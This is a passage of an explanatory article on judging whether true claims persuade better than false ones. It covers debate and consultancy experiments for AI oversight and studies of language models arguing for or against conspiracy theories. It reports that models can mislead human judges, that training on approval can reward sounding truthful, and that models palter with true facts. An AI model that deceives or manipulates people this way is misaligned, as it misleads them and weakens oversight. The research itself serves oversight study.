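# Judge accuracy and belief shift as measures of whether truth persuades better than falsehood

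## Two ways to ask whether truth persuades better

Researchers have recently used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to test whether true claims persuade people better than false ones. In these experiments, people argue with a model or judge arguments that models have written. Some experimenters count how often people end up choosing the right answer, while others measure how far people's stated beliefs move. The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same conversation.

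A person sits in a canoe floating in a swimming pool, with a rock in the canoe. If the person takes the rock out and puts it into the pool, does the water level go up or down? Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote this puzzle and 29 others for the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The answer is down, because the rock displaces its own weight of water in the canoe but only its own volume on the bottom, and rock is denser than water. Suppose a woman gives "down" a 30% chance of being right, and raises that to 45% after someone explains the physics to her. If she has to choose, she still picks "up". A researcher who counts correct answers would therefore find no effect of the explanation, while one who compares her two ratings would find a gain of 15 percentage points toward the truth.

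Both researchers' findings are correct. One measured what she would decide, and the other measured how much the argument changed her belief. Her wrong answer doesn't prove that the truth had no effect on her, nor does the 15-point shift prove that it convinced her.

### The basic terms

The woman in the example is the judge, the person (or in some experiments the AI model) whose answer or belief the researcher measures after the arguments. Psychologists more often call the judge a "participant" or "target". The persuader is the person or model who argues for one answer, true or false. Experimenters usually assign that answer so that persuaders can't pick the side they find easier to defend.

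A forced choice is a question where the judge must pick from a fixed set of answers, usually two. Judge accuracy is the share of these questions the judge answers correctly, so a judge who guesses between two answers scores 50% on average. The persuasion success rate is the share of judges whose final answer matches the persuader's, whether or not it is correct.

Belief shift is the change in the judge's rated belief from before the arguments to after them. Researchers normally count it as positive when the judge moves toward the persuader's assigned position, so a large positive shift can mean that the judge moved away from the truth. For example, if the correct answer is "down" and a persuader arguing for "up" lowers the judge's belief in "down" from 70% to 55%, the shift is +15 points toward the assigned position and −15 points toward the truth.

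The judge receives arguments in one of two main formats. In a debate, two persuaders argue for opposing answers, while in a consultancy, one persuader argues alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave consultancy its name and its usual rule, under which the persuader has a 50% chance of having to defend the correct answer. The judge knows only that the persuader may be defending the wrong answer, and can question them before deciding.

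Truth advantage is the amount by which arguing for a true claim persuades more than arguing for a false one under the same conditions. Its units depend on the measure. Suppose persuaders move judges by 12 points on average when they argue for true answers and by 8 when they argue for false ones: the truth advantage is 4 points of belief. Suppose they win over 70% of judges with true answers and 50% with false ones: it is 20 points of success rate. Judge accuracy is not itself a truth advantage, but on two-answer questions where persuaders defend the true and the false answer equally often, each number fixes the other:

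judge accuracy = 50% + ½ × (success rate for true answers − success rate for false answers)

The judge is right when a persuader arguing for the true answer succeeds or when one arguing for the false answer fails. Suppose each kind of persuader appears in half the cases, and they succeed 70% and 50% of the time, respectively. The judge is then right in 70% of the first half and 50% of the second, or 60% overall. The same calculation applies to debate, where one side wins whenever the other loses, so accuracy equals the honest side's win rate.

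But a judge who already knows her physics will pick "down" whatever anyone tells her. Her accuracy is 100% and the formula gives truth the largest possible advantage, although no one has persuaded her of anything. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore ask judges for an answer and a confidence rating both before and after the arguments. They point out that without the earlier answer, a researcher cannot separate the effect of a debate from what the judge already knew.

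Keeping the conditions the same is also harder than it sounds. If a clever persuader argues for the truth and a dull one for the falsehood, the result mostly measures cleverness. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, address this by measuring judge accuracy over debates between two copies of the same model, and over consultancies in which the same model defends each answer in turn. This equalises general skill but not conviction, since a model that would give the true answer if simply asked may argue better for the side it already leans toward. Jones and colleagues say that their own experiments with model persuaders cannot separate the effect of truth from the effect of this leaning.

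### Beliefs and attitudes

All of this assumes that one answer is correct. "The water level goes down" is either true or false, and accepting it is a belief. "The government should raise the minimum wage" is a policy position that people support or oppose, and how much they agree with it is an attitude. Many persuasion experiments measure attitudes, often on the same 0–100 scale that others use for beliefs, so the two kinds of results can look interchangeable on a chart.

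To find a truth advantage, a researcher has to compare persuaders who argue for something true with persuaders who argue for something false. If one group argues for raising the minimum wage and another against it, the researcher can learn which case moves people further, but neither position counts as the true one. A 10-point shift in support would be good evidence that the arguments work, but it would not be evidence that truth persuades. Judge accuracy can't be measured on such a question because no answer counts as correct. The persuasion success rate still can be, which is one reason to keep the two measures separate.

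An attitude experiment can bear on truth if the researcher adds a check, such as whether the factual statements in each argument are accurate. This tests whether accurate arguments change minds more than inaccurate ones, which is related to but different from whether true conclusions persuade better than false ones. A persuader can defend a true conclusion with invented facts, or a false one with carefully selected real facts.

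The line between belief and attitude is clear in principle but blurry in places. Some claims are surely true or false, but no one can determine which. Jones and colleagues mention historical, interpersonal and political matters that people never decisively resolve. Conspiracy theories raise a milder form of the problem. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, use them as stand-ins for false claims but concede that not every conspiracy theory is false. The claims they test are mostly very doubtful, which is probably good enough for comparing averages, but a physics puzzle with an answer key provides a firmer standard of truth.

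### Accuracy and the debate conjecture

Judge accuracy entered this research through a proposal for training AI systems. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game to let people supervise an AI system on questions too hard for them to check directly. Two AI agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and names the winner, and each agent is rewarded only for winning.

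Whether this produces honest answers depends on a conjecture that Irving and colleagues state as their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate it with a debate about counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below a trillion, far more than the judge could count. She must also say how many are in the lower half of that range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, the figure for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and Bob again picks out a false figure. Alice needs a new false figure in every round, while Bob only has to point to it. After about forty rounds, they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

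But Bob needs to know the right figures. The original theory assumed that an honest debater could carry out an exponential number of computational steps, more than any real system could manage on a large problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) identify this limitation in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and design new versions of the game in which an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly with the size of the problem.

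Human judges introduce problems that don't arise in arithmetic. Irving and colleagues say that whether their claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The first problem they discuss is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge accepts, Bob may have to rebut it with premises that the judge rejects, and he may lose despite being right.

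The original 2018 conjecture is about lying to a judge while an opponent stands ready to object. Khan and colleagues paraphrase it more broadly, as the assumption that telling the truth is easier than lying. In a consultancy there is no opponent, so only the judge can refute a false claim. If false claims do as well as true ones in that setting, the result does not count against the conjecture, and a truth advantage would not confirm it.

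Experiments also differ from the original game by fixing which agent is honest and which lies. Irving and colleagues let both agents choose their answers, even the same answer, so neither has to lie. For testing, they recommend assigning one agent to be honest and the other to lie, reasoning that if honesty beats every liar, an agent trained to win would learn to be honest. With the roles fixed, the natural score is how often the judge sides with the honest agent.

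Irving and colleagues also consider an alternative to counting wins, in which the judge gives one agent any score from −1 to 1 and the other agent the negative of that score. They reason that an agent losing a win-or-lose game has nothing to lose by gambling, perhaps on a misleading claim, whereas with graded scores a failed gamble can lower its score further. They also suggest asking for the judge's opinion between statements, to see whether it settles or shifts toward whoever spoke last. Michael and colleagues later had their judges state a probability for each answer on every turn, which gives both a forced choice and a belief shift from one conversation.

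### Ratings and the psychology of persuasion

Belief and attitude ratings come from psychology, where researchers have mostly studied what makes a message persuasive, whether or not it is true. Jones and colleagues describe decades of research, citing Hovland and Weiss in 1951 and Petty and Cacioppo in the 1980s, on how much a message's influence depends on whether its source seems expert, likeable or trustworthy. Studies of persuasion by language models have largely kept the psychologists' method. According to Jones and colleagues, researchers typically ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, have a model try to change their minds, and then ask again.

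Such ratings detect small changes, and they work as well for attitudes as for beliefs. They can show whether truth persuades better only if researchers choose the claims and the sides with truth in mind. Costello and colleagues ask each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they are unsure about, then randomly assign a model to argue for or against it. Their main outcome is belief on a 0–100 scale, measured before and after the conversation. If the conversations against conspiracy theories moved people further than the conversations for them, the difference would be a truth advantage in points of belief, though there is some doubt about which of the theories are false.

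There are decent reasons both to expect truth to persuade better and to doubt it. Costello and colleagues point out that true claims tend to have more and better evidence behind them, and that people are better at spotting weak arguments than is often assumed. Jones and colleagues add that someone defending a false position is more likely to fall into a contradiction that the listener can notice. But an argument can sound convincing without good evidence. A persuader who is free to make things up can choose whatever would be most persuasive if it were true, while an honest one has to work with the available facts. This freedom could even give falsehood the advantage, and it should matter most when the listener knows little about the subject and has nobody else to ask.

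### Why AI researchers care

Developers train many AI systems on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kinds of answers they preferred. Michael and colleagues warn that if people cannot tell true answers from false ones, this method teaches a model to sound truthful without being so. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) offers a similar hypothesis, that an imperfect training reward leads a model to exploit the weaknesses of its human evaluators. Consultancy is a deliberately harsh imitation of this situation, in which a single expert advises a person who knows less and has an even chance of arguing for something false. If false answers win approval as easily as true ones, training on that approval will not favour the truth, and collecting more of it will not help.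 People who check a finished model's answers face the same problem. The choice of measure also matters, because a ranking records only which answer a person preferred, while a score also records by how much. A truth advantage that moves people's beliefs without changing their choices could therefore appear in the scores but not in the rankings.

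## Judge accuracy in debate experiments

Judge accuracy directly measures how often judges end up with the correct answer. It is harder to establish whether the arguments led judges to those answers, and how well researchers can do so depends on what they compare the score with.

### A trial from start to finish

In one trial, Carro and colleagues asked a judge what the United States did about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The judge, a paid online participant with no special knowledge of the subject, saw two statements. The correct one was that the country banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because such flights weren't viable. Carro and colleagues drew their true statements from specialist sources and wrote a false counterpart for each, similar in length and detail.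 They list the lack of an outside expert check on the statements as a limitation.

The judge picks a statement, then reads a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, each defending one statement. The debate lasts three rounds. In each round, both copies write up to 100 words at the same time, so neither sees the other's argument until the round is over. The copy defending the ban cites Concorde, the British-French airliner that entered service in 1976. Its opponent replies that a government cannot ban a kind of aircraft that nobody has built.

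After reading the debate, the judge picks an answer again, and this second pick counts toward judge accuracy. The researchers prepared each debate with the answers in two orders, because some judges favour an answer based on its position. Khan and colleagues found this bias especially strong in GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest of their model judges. In some experiments, the judge can also question the debaters between rounds. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were equally accurate whether or not they could do so.

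### What each comparison rules out

If judges are right 70% of the time over many trials, they aren't just guessing, but they may have already known some of the answers or found some of the wrong ones implausible. To check this, Khan and colleagues gave some judges only the question and the two answers. Without the arguments, people were right 60% of the time about stories they hadn't read, so debate has to raise accuracy above 60% to show that the arguments helped. The first pick in Carro and colleagues' trials serves the same purpose.

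A debate also gives the judge information, so a rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% might come from two persuaders challenging each other, or only from hearing somebody who had read the story. Consultancy helps to separate these explanations, because the judge hears from an informed persuader who has no opponent. Khan and colleagues limited both formats to 900 words in total, so the debate judges didn't have more to read. They also measured how accurate model judges were when given the whole story, which shows how much accuracy could improve.

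Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that consultancy can look artificially bad when a consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. Half of all consultants are wrong by design, while a knowledgeable adviser who could choose which answer to defend would be wrong less often. An experiment in which debate beats consultancy is therefore good evidence that an opponent helps when the adviser is unreliable, but much weaker evidence that debate beats asking a decent expert.

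### Stories the judge has not read

Much of this research uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three short quotations as evidence. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They could always open the story, but at around 5,000 words it was too long to read in that time. In some tasks they also saw the quotations, and in others both the quotations and the arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

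The researchers wondered whether the arguments had failed because the writers never answered each other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they added a round of counter-arguments. Judges were still about as accurate with the arguments as without them.

Khan and colleagues got very different results from the same set of questions. Their debaters were language models that argued for three rounds, and the judge couldn't see the story at all. The debaters could quote from it, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Judges were right this often:

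| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

The 89% accuracy for people who had read the story comes from the creators of QuALITY, and Khan and colleagues expect that such readers would score higher on the questions selected for the debate experiment. Even so, people who read a debate came close to the accuracy of people who had read the story. For model judges, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between having no information about the story and having the full text.

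The formula from the previous section converts the consultancy figures into a truth advantage. When model judges are right 54% of the time, consultants with true answers succeed only 8 points more often than consultants with false ones. When human judges are right 78% of the time, the difference is 56 points. But the difference would have been 20 points even if the consultants had said nothing, because people were right 60% of the time unaided.

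Quotations probably explain much of why debate worked here after failing for Parrish and colleagues. The experiments also differed in the debaters, the number of rounds, the time limit and the judge's access to the story, which is too much to say for certain. When Khan and colleagues repeated their test with a model judge and removed the quotations, leaving only the arguments, accuracy fell. When they showed only the quotations, accuracy rose above its level with both, so the persuaders' own words helped the side defending the wrong answer. In Parrish and colleagues' 2022 work, people also did best with quotations and no arguments.

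Debaters can choose verified quotations misleadingly, but they cannot invent them. Khan and colleagues concede that without the verification tool, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge could not find out. The 88% accuracy therefore applies to human judges whose debaters can prove what the text says. People assessing claims about medicine or history often have no guarantee that the evidence they are shown is real.

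The choice of questions also favoured the truth. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. This helps make the answer key reliable, but it also means that each story clearly supported the right answer. Where the evidence is thin or mixed, an honest debater has less to quote, and the truth advantage may well be smaller.

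### When persuaders become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. To strengthen a debater, they had the model write up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one that a second model predicted a judge would find most convincing. They then ran a tournament among 20 debaters of different strengths and rated them on the scale used for chess players. Debaters earned higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and the difference was larger for stronger debaters. Judges were more accurate with more persuasive models when copies of the same model debated each other, but less accurate with more persuasive models in consultancy.

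The result for debate is encouraging because the researchers selected arguments for their appeal to a judge, never for being true. Arithmetic may explain part of the result for consultancy, which looks alarming. If consultants always succeeded, the judge would be right half the time, because half of all consultants defend a false answer. Suppose consultants succeed 90% of the time with true answers and 50% with false ones, so that the judge is right 70% of the time. Greater skill can add at most 10 percentage points to the higher rate but up to 50 to the lower one, so accuracy is likely to fall even if the stronger consultants are not especially good at deception.

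One possible explanation, from Khan and colleagues, is that training on human feedback had already made their models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. They also suggest that selecting for persuasiveness lets a consultant discover deceptive approaches. The accuracy figures cannot separate this effect from the ceiling on how much better the models could get at defending correct answers. Debate has no such ceiling effect, because any skill that helps one side win a round makes the other side lose it.

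### Problems the judge can see in full

When the judge can't read the story, debate is partly a way to pass information to the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and image tasks, with weaker models as judges. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks. Carro and colleagues add that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate offered little benefit over having the judge answer alone, and could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

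Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate does help such a judge. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle. A critic then says whether it agrees, and a weaker model, the judge, labels the solution correct or incorrect. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to argue against its own assessment, so the experiment can't compare equally motivated arguments for truth and falsehood. It does test whether a judge can use a sound objection.

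They report macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy because a judge can get high accuracy by accepting every solution. One of their proposers, Qwen3.5-122B, solves 74% of the programming problems on its own, so a judge who accepted all its solutions would be about 74% accurate. For each label, F1 combines how often the judge is right when using that label with the share of cases where the label is right that the judge finds. Macro-F1 is the average over the two labels. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", or about 0.42 overall. Plain accuracy is much less misleading in experiments like Khan and colleagues', where each question has one true and one false answer and the researchers swap the answers' positions.

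By this measure, debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, by about 14 to 16 points with the researchers' main prompt. A simpler prompt halved the gain in the one pairing where they report it. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise objections as testimony instead of checking them. Because both conditions were absent in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairings are few for a general rule.

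Dropping the later rounds also made no measurable difference, and a single critique produced most of the benefit. On these tasks, the judge gained from an independent second opinion but hardly at all from the back-and-forth of debate.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

The experiment with the supersonic flights is among the most recent and tested people directly. Of the 507 participants in Carro and colleagues' five human experiments, 92 answered the same question before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 people) to 57.6% (53 people), with 19 people switching from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead, and their accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

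The debate result is statistically significant, but it comes from a small group whose initial accuracy was unusually low. Fifty-three of the 92 final answers were correct, only seven more than coin tosses would give on average, and coin tosses would land at least that far from half about one time in six. The direction in which people switched is better evidence. Of the 23 people who changed their answer, 19 moved toward the truth. If they had merely guessed again, 13 or 14 would have done so, which is more than half because more people started out wrong than right.

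Two further groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read debates and answered before discussing them. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither gain was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is probably a better estimate of the effect of reading a debate than the headline figure of sixteen points. Discussion among the human judges did not improve accuracy further on average.

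Reading debates did not consistently make Carro and colleagues' model judges more accurate. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts from training, which left them little room to improve. To create more room, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false general belief about the topic, which lowered starting accuracy to around 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from Google, then improved by ten points, while Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. Some of these models may have been obeying the instruction instead of weighing the arguments, so their errors are hard to interpret.

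Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and consultancy on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They had 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judge factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The persuaders were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite. Over 448 sessions of each format, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

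Debate brought both groups to about the same accuracy, 71% for people with mainstream views and 69% for sceptics. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% in the mainstream group but rose from 59% to 64% among sceptics. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore 15 points in the mainstream group but only 4.7 among sceptics, which is small enough to be chance. These results don't support the common worry that debate would fail on people who distrust the scientific consensus, though 68 people are a small sample from which to generalise.

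The consultancy sessions also show that a flat accuracy score can be misleading. Accuracy hardly moved, but among judges who initially disagreed with their consultant, the truth was considerably more persuasive than falsehood. Rahman and colleagues report that consultants with the correct answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, while consultants with the wrong answer persuaded 51% of those who had started out right.

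Accuracy still fell because more judges started with the correct answer and could be talked out of it. Correct consultants faced 83 judges who disagreed with them and converted 62, while incorrect consultants faced 140 and converted 71. A few judges also turned against a consultant they had initially agreed with, leaving six fewer correct answers overall. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because judges who started out wrong may have been less confident or judging different claims. But truth can evidently have an advantage of about 24 points among people who need persuading without improving accuracy.

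### Answers that stay the same

Most judges in these experiments finish with the answer they started with. In Carro and colleagues' debate group, 69 of the 92 judges did so, and the change in accuracy comes entirely from the other 23. Rahman and colleagues found that judges changed their answer in about a quarter of debate sessions. Judges' confidence ratings, however, moved toward the truth in about 60% of sessions, so much of the movement did not affect the accuracy score.

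## Belief shift in persuasion experiments

Persuasion experiments treat the shift in a judge's belief as the main result. In the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model summarises the theory the judge described, and the judge rates that summary before and after the conversation. The rating scale runs from 0 ("Definitely false") to 100 ("Definitely true"), with 50 labelled "Uncertain". If a judge's rating drops from 60 to 45 after she hears the case against a theory, her shift is +15, because she moved toward the persuader's position.

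Participants in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used one such slider for both beliefs and attitudes. For a factual claim, 70% meant a 70% probability that it was true, and for an opinion it meant fairly strong agreement. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured only attitudes, specifically people's agreement with statements about British politics.

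People's ratings can change even when nobody tries to persuade them. To allow for this, researchers randomly assign some judges to a control group, which answers the same questions but has no persuasive conversation:

persuasive effect = average shift after persuasion − average shift in the control group

If judges who hear the arguments move 14 points toward the persuader's position and the control group moves 2 points the same way, the effect is 12 points. Hackenburg and colleagues instead compare the two groups' second ratings, adjusting for their first ratings. This estimates the same effect because random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start.

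### What a control conversation removes

In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested how much of the shift in such experiments comes from the arguments. They used a format from their earlier *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which people describe a conspiracy theory they find convincing and a model argues against it. The second of their two experiments included 903 Americans who had rated their theory at 50 or above. Among those who discussed the theory with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, average belief fell 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. The control group talked to the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. Their belief in their theories fell by 1.4 points.

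We would expect a small fall in the control group because of how the researchers chose participants. Someone whose ratings vary between 45 and 55 gets into the experiment on a day when she answers 55 but not on a day when she answers 45. Her next rating will probably be lower than the one that got her in, whatever she talks about in between. This effect, called regression to the mean, can explain about a tenth of the fall in the treated group, and the researchers can use the control group to subtract it.

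### What it leaves in

Subtracting the control group's shift does not remove demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researcher wants. A participant who has just heard a model argue against her theory can guess what the researcher hopes to see and may lower her rating to oblige, while a control participant who has been talking about cats has no such cue.

Most direct tests have found small demand effects. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2018), Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected. This did not change the results, and even paying participants to give the expected answers did not consistently change them. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth changed what participants believed the researcher wanted in 11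 classic tasks, and estimated bounds on the bias that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In Costello and colleagues' first study, where one standard deviation of the starting ratings was about 11.5 points, a bias of that size would be about 1.5 points. A review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), also concludes that the likely impact is limited.

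*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, relays the objection that demand effects may look weak in survey experiments only because participants don't notice what the researcher wants. People who exchange several messages with a model about a theory they chose themselves are presumably paying more attention than people clicking through a survey, so the weak demand effects found in surveys may not carry over to them.

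*Just the Facts* offers a more relevant test. In its first experiment, with 1,290 people, one version of the model told participants that their theory was false and was instructed to persuade them without evidence or reasoning. They could guess the desired answer as easily as the other participants, yet their belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 points for those who heard the usual arguments. A wish to please the researcher is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, although people may find it easier to go along when they have been given a reason. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also told one group in advance that the model would try to change their minds. Belief in that group fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably different from the usual result, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points.

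Demand effects distort the measured truth advantage only if they are larger in one direction than the other. If people add 2 points to please a persuader arguing for a theory and subtract 2 points to please one arguing against it, both shifts are too large, but the difference in their sizes is correct. However, people may assume that scientists would prefer them to doubt conspiracy theories, which would exaggerate only the shifts away from the theories and make truth look more persuasive than it is.

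Asking the same question twice can also affect the answer, since people may want to appear consistent. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six experiments in each of three samples, with 13,163 Americans in total, and randomly varied whether people answered once or twice. The estimated effect was smaller in 16 of the 18 comparisons when people answered twice. In one sample, telling people that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget raised support for it by 11.1 points out of 100 when they were asked only afterwards, but by 6.8 points when they were also asked before. In another sample, the increases were 6.3 and 5.6 points. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most experiments, because knowing where each person started makes the estimates much more precise.

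Sometimes a judge lowers her rating without changing her mind about the theory. Suppose she rates the statement that the US government planned the 9/11 attacks, as shown by the way the towers fell. If the model persuades her that the towers fell from ordinary causes, she might lower her rating while still believing in the plot. To check for this, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had some people rate summaries of their theories that left out their reasons for believing them. Belief fell by 13.3 points, no less than with the usual summaries.

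The slider adds further error because people round their answers. Someone whose belief rises from 62 to 67 may report 60 and 70, or 65 both times. This rounding mostly cancels out in an average over hundreds of people, but it matters more when researchers count how many people moved by at least a fixed amount, because a rounded answer can fall exactly on the cut-off. The ends of the scale are a bigger problem, because a judge who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points but can fall by 90. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the issues for their first set of conversations partly because public support for them was moderate, and Costello and colleagues analysed only people who started between 25 and 75.

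### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans in total. Each person discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o and could send it up to ten messages. Another model first screened out descriptions that expressed firm belief or disbelief. Starting with unsure people let the researchers randomly assign GPT-4o to argue for or against the theory. If GPT-4o had instead argued believers out of theories and sceptics into them, any difference in belief shift could have come from differences between believers and sceptics.

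The table gives the average change in points. The last two columns show how accurate the model's factual statements were, as rated from 0 to 100 by a second model with web search.

| Study | Persuader | Belief rose when the model argued for | Belief fell when the model argued against | Truth advantage | Accuracy, for | Accuracy, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,092 people) | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.7 | 12.1 | −1.6 | 70 | 79 |
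| 2 (814 people) | Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 | 77 | 89 |
| 3 (818 people) | Standard GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.8 | 11.2 | +6.4 | 90 | 91 |

The differences in the first two studies are not statistically significant. This doesn't prove the effects are equal, but the studies are large enough to rule out a big truth advantage in the measured shifts. Judging by the margins of error that Costello and colleagues report, the difference could plausibly lie between 4 points in favour of falsehood and 1 point in favour of truth in Study 1, and between about 2 points for falsehood and 4 points for truth in Study 2.

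One weakness is that neither study had a control group that held a neutral conversation. Random assignment shows that the conversations caused the 25.8-point gap between the two groups in Study 1, but not how much each kind of conversation contributed. If everyone's rating would have dropped by 2 points anyway, arguing for a theory raised belief by 15.7 points and arguing against it lowered belief by only 10.1. An upward drift would instead shift the comparison in favour of the truth. The finding that the two effects were nearly equal therefore assumes that ratings would have stayed about the same without any argument.

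Study 3 showed a clear advantage for truth. Telling the model to use only accurate claims barely changed the effect of its arguments against the theories but cut the effect of its arguments for them by more than half. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, compared with under 1% of those where it was supposed to argue against it. The researchers read 60 of these failed conversations and found that the model often began by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it presented the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in the failed conversations, which implies that it rose by about 8 points when the model did argue for the theory.

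Costello and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, using only theories for which the model would have argued either side. The truth advantage was 3.2 points, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 6.1. This smaller figure better estimates how people respond to each side's arguments when both sides must stick to the facts. The rest of the advantage in Study 3, roughly half, came from the persuader changing sides, which would be useful in a deployed chatbot but is little evidence of whether listeners can tell a good case from a bad one.

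Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three studies. Costello and colleagues describe this as paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Checking each statement separately would not reveal this, because a persuader might, for example, mention real government secrecy about an event but leave out the ordinary reason for it.

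### The spread behind equal averages

In Study 1, belief shifted by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who received the model's arguments against a conspiracy theory, compared with 8% of those who received its arguments for one. Shifts of at least 10 or 20 points were more common among people who received arguments for a theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that the arguments for a theory convinced many people that it might have some merit, while the arguments against it persuaded fewer people but led them to abandon it more completely.

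The average shifts are about equal because these differences offset each other. Counting only shifts of 40 points or more would make truth look twice as effective, while counting shifts of 10 points would put falsehood ahead. Which comparison is more useful depends on whether it matters more that a few people change their minds completely or that many become a little more suspicious.

However, the limits of the scale may explain some of the difference. The average starting rating was around 55, which left more room to fall than to rise. Someone who started at 65 could fall by 40 points but not rise by 40. The researchers also looked at the full spread only after collecting the data. It would be worth planning this comparison in advance in a new experiment with equal room in both directions. Still, there were large upward shifts. One person who discussed the theory that the government sprays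 chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour went from 49 to 99.

People liked the persuader better when it argued for the theory. In Study 1 they rated the quality of its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 when it argued against the theory. They also said it gave them more new information and was more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. The pattern was the same with standard GPT-4o in Study 2. One explanation from Costello and colleagues is that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a persuader arguing against the theory was challenging their judgment. Judging by the ratings for new information, people may also have already heard some of the case against the theory.

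How highly people rate an argument is a poor measure of how much it changes their beliefs. In Study 1, the side defending conspiracy theories received better ratings but did not change beliefs significantly more. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward it for defending conspiracy theories.

### Is a conspiracy theory a false claim?

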